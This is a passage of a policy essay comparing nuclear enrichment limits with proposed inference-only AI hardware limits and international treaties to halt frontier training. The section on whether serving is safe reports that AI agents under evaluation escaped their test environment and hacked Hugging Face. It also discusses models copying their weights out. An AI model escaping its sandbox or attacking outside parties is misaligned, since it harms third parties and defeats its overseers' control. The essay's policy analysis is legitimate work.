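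Some of the rules restricted connections, much as an interconnect limit would. At Fordow, Iran kept the equipment for four cascades, except the pipes that could join one cascade to another. For some research centrifuges, Iran had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted gas remixed and nobody could draw off the product.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. It could also use instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmitted their condition. Its monitoring covered uranium ore for 25 years and the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20.

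### What happened to the limits

Iran carried out the main reductions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges. The agreement let Iran keep the removed machines in a monitored hall at Natanz.

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, and Iran later exceeded its limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that by March 2022 a US official put the breakout time at as little as one week. Before the United States bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Holdren calculates that enriching all of it to 93 per cent would take about 1,500 SWU. Iran's plants had an estimated capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so in theory they could have produced material for 11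 to 14 bombs in five to nine days.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel National News, citing Reuters, reported that the US estimate of Iran's breakout time was nine months to a year, the same as after the 2025 strikes, because Iran had kept its highly enriched uranium. Holdren thinks public information is too incomplete for a firm estimate. He calculates that a quarter of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium and 1 per cent of its old centrifuges would be enough to make material for three bombs in four and a half months.

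Iran reaffirmed in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2015 agreement as effectively no longer in force.

The limits lengthened the breakout time, but they depended on the parties continuing to observe them. US officials said that restoring the limits would have lengthened the breakout time again, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) had already warned that this knowledge "cannot be erased".

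### Changing the reactor or its fuel

Plutonium is another route to a bomb. Reactors make it from U-238, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that would have run on natural uranium and could have produced weapons-grade plutonium. The 2015 agreement required a new design limited to 20 megawatts, with fuel enriched to at most 3.67 per cent.

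The design figures in *Annex I* imply about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium after each 250-day operating cycle. About 78 per cent of it would be Pu-239, the form that bomb designers want, compared with over 90 per cent in weapons-grade plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the IAEA's figure for a first bomb as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Even if Iran replaced the whole core after every cycle, it would take about five years of operation to produce that much:

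(8 ÷ 1.1) × 250 days ≈ 1,800 days

The agreement backed up the reactor's design with other requirements. Iran promised to send the used fuel abroad for the life of the reactor and not to reprocess any for 15 years. It also had to remove the old reactor's core vessel and fill its openings with concrete. Iran removed the vessel, but the rebuilt reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

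An earlier attempt to replace reactors failed in North Korea. In 1994, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched fuel, if North Korea froze and eventually dismantled reactors better suited to making plutonium for bombs. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. The new reactors were never finished, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

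Light-water reactors also make plutonium. Holdren's example of a large power reactor uses 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, about 1 per cent of used fuel is fissile plutonium, which would be about 200 kilograms a year, or 25 times the IAEA's figure for a bomb. The Center does not consider power reactors a major threat, because the percentage is so low. The plutonium is less suitable for weapons than what Arak's original design would have produced, but much of the protection comes from inspections and the difficulty of reprocessing highly radioactive fuel.

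Changing the fuel has worked better in research reactors. Many originally used uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and since 1978 a US programme has helped operators convert dozens of them to fuel enriched to below 20 per cent. A thief or government that seized the new fuel would have to enrich it further to make a bomb.

### The international fuel-cycle evaluation

The most thorough search for a technical solution was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. President Carter had proposed it, partly to develop fuel cycles that would be harder to misuse. A fuel cycle covers everything from mining uranium to disposing of or reusing the spent fuel. Skjoldebrand reports in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* that 66 countries took part and the working groups held 134 meetings.

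The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) reports the evaluation's conclusion that no fuel cycle is totally free of the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and that none is in itself incompatible with non-proliferation. This conclusion suited the Commission, which wanted to keep the option of recycling plutonium, but an American official reported a similar finding to the US nuclear regulator. His *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) says that technical measures greatly reduce the risk of theft but have only a limited influence on proliferation. According to the evaluation, inspections and accounting were more important, and international arrangements such as shared enrichment plants were potentially more important still.

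This distinction between theft and proliferation also matters for AI hardware, because a government can rebuild equipment that a thief would have to use as it is. *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, a US engineering study of an international fuel centre, concludes that designs that deny use of the material can provide time for an international response. Inference-only hardware would be meant to do the same against a state.

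According to Hanrahan's summary, the evaluation considered plants for low-enriched uranium extremely difficult to convert to highly enriched uranium. Many enrichment plants then used gaseous diffusion, which needs far more stages than centrifuges and takes much longer to settle at a new enrichment level. The judgement is now outdated because centrifuges have made conversion much faster. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, describe commercial plants as a substantial challenge to timely detection.

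### Comparing uranium with compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* bases its comparison with nuclear energy on the physical scale of frontier training, which needs large, visible facilities whose computing power outsiders can measure. The AI supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. According to the paper, better algorithms or advances in distributed training would weaken its case.

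A centrifuge enriches uranium in the same way for reactor fuel as for bombs, and an AI chip does the same kind of multiplication in serving as in training. But producing reactor fuel completes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, whereas answering users' questions does not bring a chip owner closer to a new pretrained model unless the owner keeps the text for training. The nearest equivalent to a stockpile of enriched uranium is a partly trained model.

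Much of the warning time in the Iran agreement came from keeping enrichment far below civilian needs. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs about 150,000 SWU a year, and the permitted centrifuges could supply roughly 3 per cent of that. Russia provided the fuel, so Iran could still run the reactor. A country under an inference-only limit would instead keep enough chips to serve its own economy. This is more ambitious, because a fleet of that size could complete a training run quickly once someone removed the limit. A country that kept few chips and bought its inference from abroad would be closer to Iran's position under the agreement.

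Limits on either technology can be easy or hard to reverse. A network switch that turns off fast links is easy to change back, like the centrifuges stored at Natanz, which Iran could reinstall. Weights built into a chip's circuits are harder to undo, more like the concrete in the Arak reactor vessel. Knowledge gained in either field is also hard to remove. If engineers developed better low-communication training while a limit was suspended, restoring the limit would give less protection than before.

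Uranium has a great advantage in measurement because physics fixes the work needed to make a kilogram at 93 per cent, for given feed and waste concentrations, and better centrifuges cannot reduce it. Holdren explains that even uranium at 60 per cent can make a powerful weapon, so the line between fuel and bomb material is not perfectly sharp, but the properties of uranium do not change from year to year.

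No physical constant links the number of operations in a training run to the model's danger. Scher and Thiergart use training compute only as a proxy for risk. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a ten-year cap, like the one on Iran's centrifuges, would have to fall about a thousandfold over its term to give the same protection.

A cap on the number of machines also becomes less effective as the machines improve. Iran's newest centrifuges do 6 to 10 SWU a year, up to about ten times as much as an IR-1. The 2015 agreement dealt with this by allowing only IR-1s for production and restricting tests of newer models. AI chips improve quickly too, so a compute agreement would have to restrict new chips or regularly reduce the number allowed.

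Inspectors could count chips much as they count centrifuges. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. This tracking resembles the IAEA's monitoring of centrifuge parts. But a traffic monitor gives weaker evidence than an enrichment meter, because it measures only the volume of data and not, as the meter does, the property that makes the material dangerous.

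The time available for a response may also be much shorter than in the nuclear case. If the IAEA suspected undeclared activity at an Iranian site, the procedure for settling a dispute over access could take 24 days. A large fleet converted to training could finish a run of 10^24 operations within hours, though the largest runs would still take weeks or months. After breakout, a country must still build a weapon from the material, and Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for that step. A developer could start using a new model on the same chips almost immediately, though it might first test the model or train it further.

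Finally, governments can remove uranium from a country. The agreement required Iran to dilute its excess or sell it abroad, and the IAEA could check how much remained, but a developer could hand over a model's weights and secretly keep an identical copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre. A strict interconnect limit would help, since a large model would take months to leave a pod through the slow link. Once a copy has left, inspectors have no reliable way to find out how many others exist.

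## Treaty proposals that would permit limited hardware, and their critics

Several groups have drafted agreements that would stop frontier training while letting countries keep running AI models. Most of the drafts cap training compute, measured in FLOP, and treat restricted hardware as one way to enforce the caps. The October 2026 plan for a hardwired pause instead relies mainly on changing which chips factories may make.

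### The MIRI agreement and the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the creation of AI far superior to people at every mental task, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities.

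The ban starts at a level of training compute below what some existing models used. *An International Agreement* estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies could keep serving both models but could not train another on that scale. Monitors would therefore begin by establishing whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would at first have continuing access to the chips. The coalition would also try to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the need for inspections.

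Three months earlier, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented interconnect limits as one option for this monitoring. His alternatives were security features on the chips, which a state that owns the chips might defeat, and rerunning part of the work elsewhere.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers say they are not policymakers and their numbers are guesses. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would limit post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, to 10^23 FLOP. Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would have to send the agency the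 training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, a period the agency could extend.

Under Article VII of the draft, the agency could restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and the data centre's network, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. It could also cap the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision, though a cap on memory bandwidth would hurt serving more than training. If the agency could not get enough assurance by any method, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Operators would have a strong reason to accept an interconnect limit, because they might otherwise be unable to serve anyone.

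*Article VIII* restricts research that could undermine the treaty, including work on distributed training and on training with consumer hardware. The agency would classify each activity as "controlled", which means monitored, or "banned". Restricting this research would help preserve an interconnect limit by slowing progress on low-communication training. But the article also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips. That restriction would probably cover a new inference-only chip that served models more cheaply, so the agency would have to classify work on such a chip as controlled rather than banned to allow it.

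An interconnect limit could not enforce all the treaty's thresholds. A pod of 128 H100s with no outside link would reach the post-training limit in about 23 days. Inspectors would have to check what the pods were computing or require much smaller ones. Even 16 H100s, the largest group an owner could keep undeclared, would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and the post-training limit in six months. Such runs would be illegal, but the agency would depend on intelligence services and whistleblowers to find them.

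The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether the operations spent generating attempts count towards the limit. If they do not, a run with the same ratio of generation to training compute as INTELLECT-2 could be five and a half times larger.

### Proposals made in 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure. All new training would then stop, "probably via something like inference-only verification", and resume after long negotiations.

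Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says that both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other country could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that research in the training centres would be public, while the centres serving customers would stay private. The interview's summary puts the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent. It also calls on engineers to build "inference-only retrofit kits" for existing chips.

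Later in July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, which did not specify any policy.

The AI Futures Project responded in August with proposals for US law. Under the simplest, a temporary pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers and leave any surplus idle. A longer-lasting version would require them to use perhaps 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Neither version changes the hardware, and both leave a loophole because inference can produce training data, as it does in reinforcement learning.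 An outside customer could generate the data and sell it back to the company. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. It would encourage companies that crossed those thresholds to move chips and staff to inference, new applications or safety research. IFP also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. It stresses that under this policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so its aim is much more modest than MIRI's.

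None of these texts is an official position of the United States, China or the European Union. MIRI acknowledged in *An International Agreement* that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. For the dialogue, IFP recommends joint guidelines and preparations for verification, which both governments could support without agreeing to stop any training.

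### What each proposal permits and what happens if it fails

| Proposal | What stays legal | Who enforces it | If a state leaves or the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Serving existing models; training up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval above 10^22 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Export controls, sanctions and possibly action to disrupt AI development |
| Draft treaty | Much the same, but at most 10^23 FLOP for training existing models further | An international agency with a 15-member council | A year's notice, during which large clusters leave the country or are disabled |
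| Plan A | Serving during the pause; later, training up to a shared ceiling | Each government, while the others verify | Destruction of chips added since the deal |
| AI Futures Project's US pause | Serving outside customers | Auditors in the companies | US lawmakers could repeal it |

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, differs from all of these. Its firmware limit on networking would work like a licence, so an operator with permission could still train. The limit would be easy to combine with a treaty that allowed some large training runs.

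The choice of who enforces a treaty could be a serious obstacle. The MIRI agreement starts with an executive council of only the United States and China, because no agreement would work without them. In the draft treaty, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states have seats, and most decisions need a simple majority. The United States and China could both vote against an inspection on their own territory and still lose. Smaller countries might find that fairer, but the two countries with most of the frontier developers would have less reason to join.

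The rules on leaving differ even more. A state that withdrew from the draft treaty would have to give up or disable every cluster above 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could then neither train the largest models nor serve them efficiently. That would discourage states from leaving, but make joining more dangerous for a country whose economy relied on AI. The agency would have to disable the clusters early in the year of notice, because a large fleet could complete even a very large training run within months.

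Plan A tries to restore the situation that existed before the agreement. Kokotajlo worries that chips will keep accumulating during a slowdown, so a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He suggests giving each side a remote switch to destroy the other's new chips. Alternatively, each country could put its new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

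Reliable inference-only chips would solve much of the same problem while requiring fewer chips to be destroyed. If factories made only these chips during a pause, serving capacity could grow with little increase in training capacity, and the parties would need to limit or destroy only ordinary chips. This is a strong argument for restricting the chip itself, but it works only if someone can design a chip that stays unsuitable for training.

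### Whether serving is safe enough to permit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluating a finished model is inference, so an inference-only limit would have permitted the computation. A slow link would hardly have hindered the attack, since an agent's commands are mostly short text. In September, OpenAI said it would pause evaluation and inference with tool use, as well as training, for its most capable models. A pause in training alone would still have let those models use tools.

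Kokotajlo regards the Hugging Face attack as a real case of losing control of AI. MIRI's *An International Agreement* accepts that once a model can cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, and that the controls on inference would be more invasive. MIRI proposes stopping training before anyone makes such a model. Scher said in August 2025 that allowing inference made sense because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. The incidents of 2026 make that assumption harder to defend, although hacking a company is far less harmful than the catastrophe MIRI fears.

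A treaty could still permit serving if it excluded the most dangerous models. Inspectors would then have to find out which model each pod was running, which is more intrusive than checking cables. Switching off every chip instead would also stop the many uses of older models that have caused no comparable trouble.

Slow links do help to contain a model. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres in Plan A with so little bandwidth that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Companies already have a reason to accept such limits, which is to protect their weights from theft, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth for this purpose. Such a limit stops a model from copying itself elsewhere but does little to stop it from sending harmful instructions.

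### Better algorithms

MIRI cites research showing that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the declaration threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Only about four years of such progress would cancel the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want from an interconnect limit. Some improvements also come suddenly; according to *An International Agreement*, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

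MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as hardware. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services to look for secret projects. The draft treaty would also allow the agency to monitor where former AI researchers work and to place auditors in organisations that once did AI research.

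Scher himself calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Chips are large, expensive and made in a few factories, while an algorithm can be a short piece of code.

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how long the halt must last. Astral Codex Ten explains that stopping algorithmic progress entirely might require authoritarian measures, so Plan A tries to make good use of the agreement within a decade or two. Plan A assumes that China might hide 1.5 per cent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI answers that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and would rather prepare for a halt of decades. An interconnect limit is more likely to survive the shorter period because the parties would have to tighten it less.

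### Science, fine-tuning and small developers

IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. MIRI also acknowledges that its plan would sacrifice useful new abilities and cause losses for industry and financial markets, but considers these harms smaller than the risk of extinction.

The thresholds leave considerable room for small projects. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, a developer could fine-tune all of Llama 3.1 405B without reporting it on:

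10^22 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 4 billion tokens

With approval, the post-training limit would be ten times as high. A university could own up to 16 H100s without declaring them. The draft treaty lets the council approve larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The effect on small developers would depend heavily on the type of hardware limit. An interconnect limit would still allow fine-tuning inside a pod, but a true inference-only chip would rule out even a tiny training run. If such chips replaced all others, nobody could use the exemptions for medicine or science. A treaty that included both inference-only chips and these exemptions would need a supervised supply of ordinary chips and rules for who could use them.

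Developers of new training methods would lose the most. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range that needs approval under MIRI's draft agreement. Approved runs may use only permitted training methods, because a new method could be evidence of banned research. Covenant AI's main contribution was a better way to train over slow links, which is the kind of work the agreement restricts. A small company could fine-tune existing models under these rules but could hardly compete by inventing a better way to train them.

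### Limits that are too easy or too hard to undo

Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could quickly reverse a limit in network equipment. In *An International Agreement*, MIRI considers the broader objection that, as long as AI chips exist, a state that abandons the agreement might have a dangerous model before others can respond. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. MIRI still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models. It hopes that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning.

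The draft treaty would permit "protective actions" if sanctions and other measures failed, or in an emergency. A state could sabotage another's AI development, seize its chips or attack its data centres, and the treaty calls on other parties not to retaliate. It describes these actions as a last resort because they risk escalation. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country may not be credible, which would weaken any limit that relies mainly on fear of punishment. Kokotajlo's proposal to build in third countries is meant to avoid this problem, but the United States and China would have to trust the host countries with essential infrastructure.

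A limit built into the chip gives more time but is more expensive to reverse. In Plan A, the two countries begin a new push to train AI in the early 2030s. If they had spent the intervening years replacing ordinary chips with inference-only ones, they would have to replace much of the fleet again. Retrofit kits that engineers could remove would suit that plan better. Supporters of a hardwired pause want a halt of perhaps ten years, long enough for most chips to wear out or become obsolete anyway. Their design also better suits MIRI's agreement, which would last until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years.

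IFP wants near-term policies to be cheap or useful for other purposes, in case the risks from automated research turn out to be small. Developing a removable limiter could meet that test, but committing factories to chips that can never train would not, unless buyers wanted those chips for their lower price or running costs.

### Whether states would accept inspection

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an agreement but cannot give the state a reason to stay in it as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. He also rejects the description of Plan A as "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

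Inspectors could do much of the work of checking an interconnect limit without seeing weights or users' conversations. For other visits, the draft treaty requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the team. The agency may conduct at most 20 such visits a year in each country unless the council changes the number, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. These rules reduce the opportunities for spying, but it would still be difficult for a country to admit a rival's inspectors to a secret military data centre.

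As for why states would join, Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's view that China shares many American worries about AI. China is also behind, so it would benefit from an agreement that held both countries at the same level. That makes the agreement less attractive to the United States, and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among its plan's drawbacks. Scher offers a reason that applies to both countries. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage, an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too. This should make leaders less tempted to cheat, but only if they believe it.

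Commercial opposition would also be strong. Scher compares AI with the ozone-depleting chemicals that countries agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's size and a company's value are not directly comparable, but investors have far more to lose with AI. Permitting inference would preserve part of that value, since companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Chipmakers would also keep some of their business if customers still wanted new chips when no new frontier models were coming.
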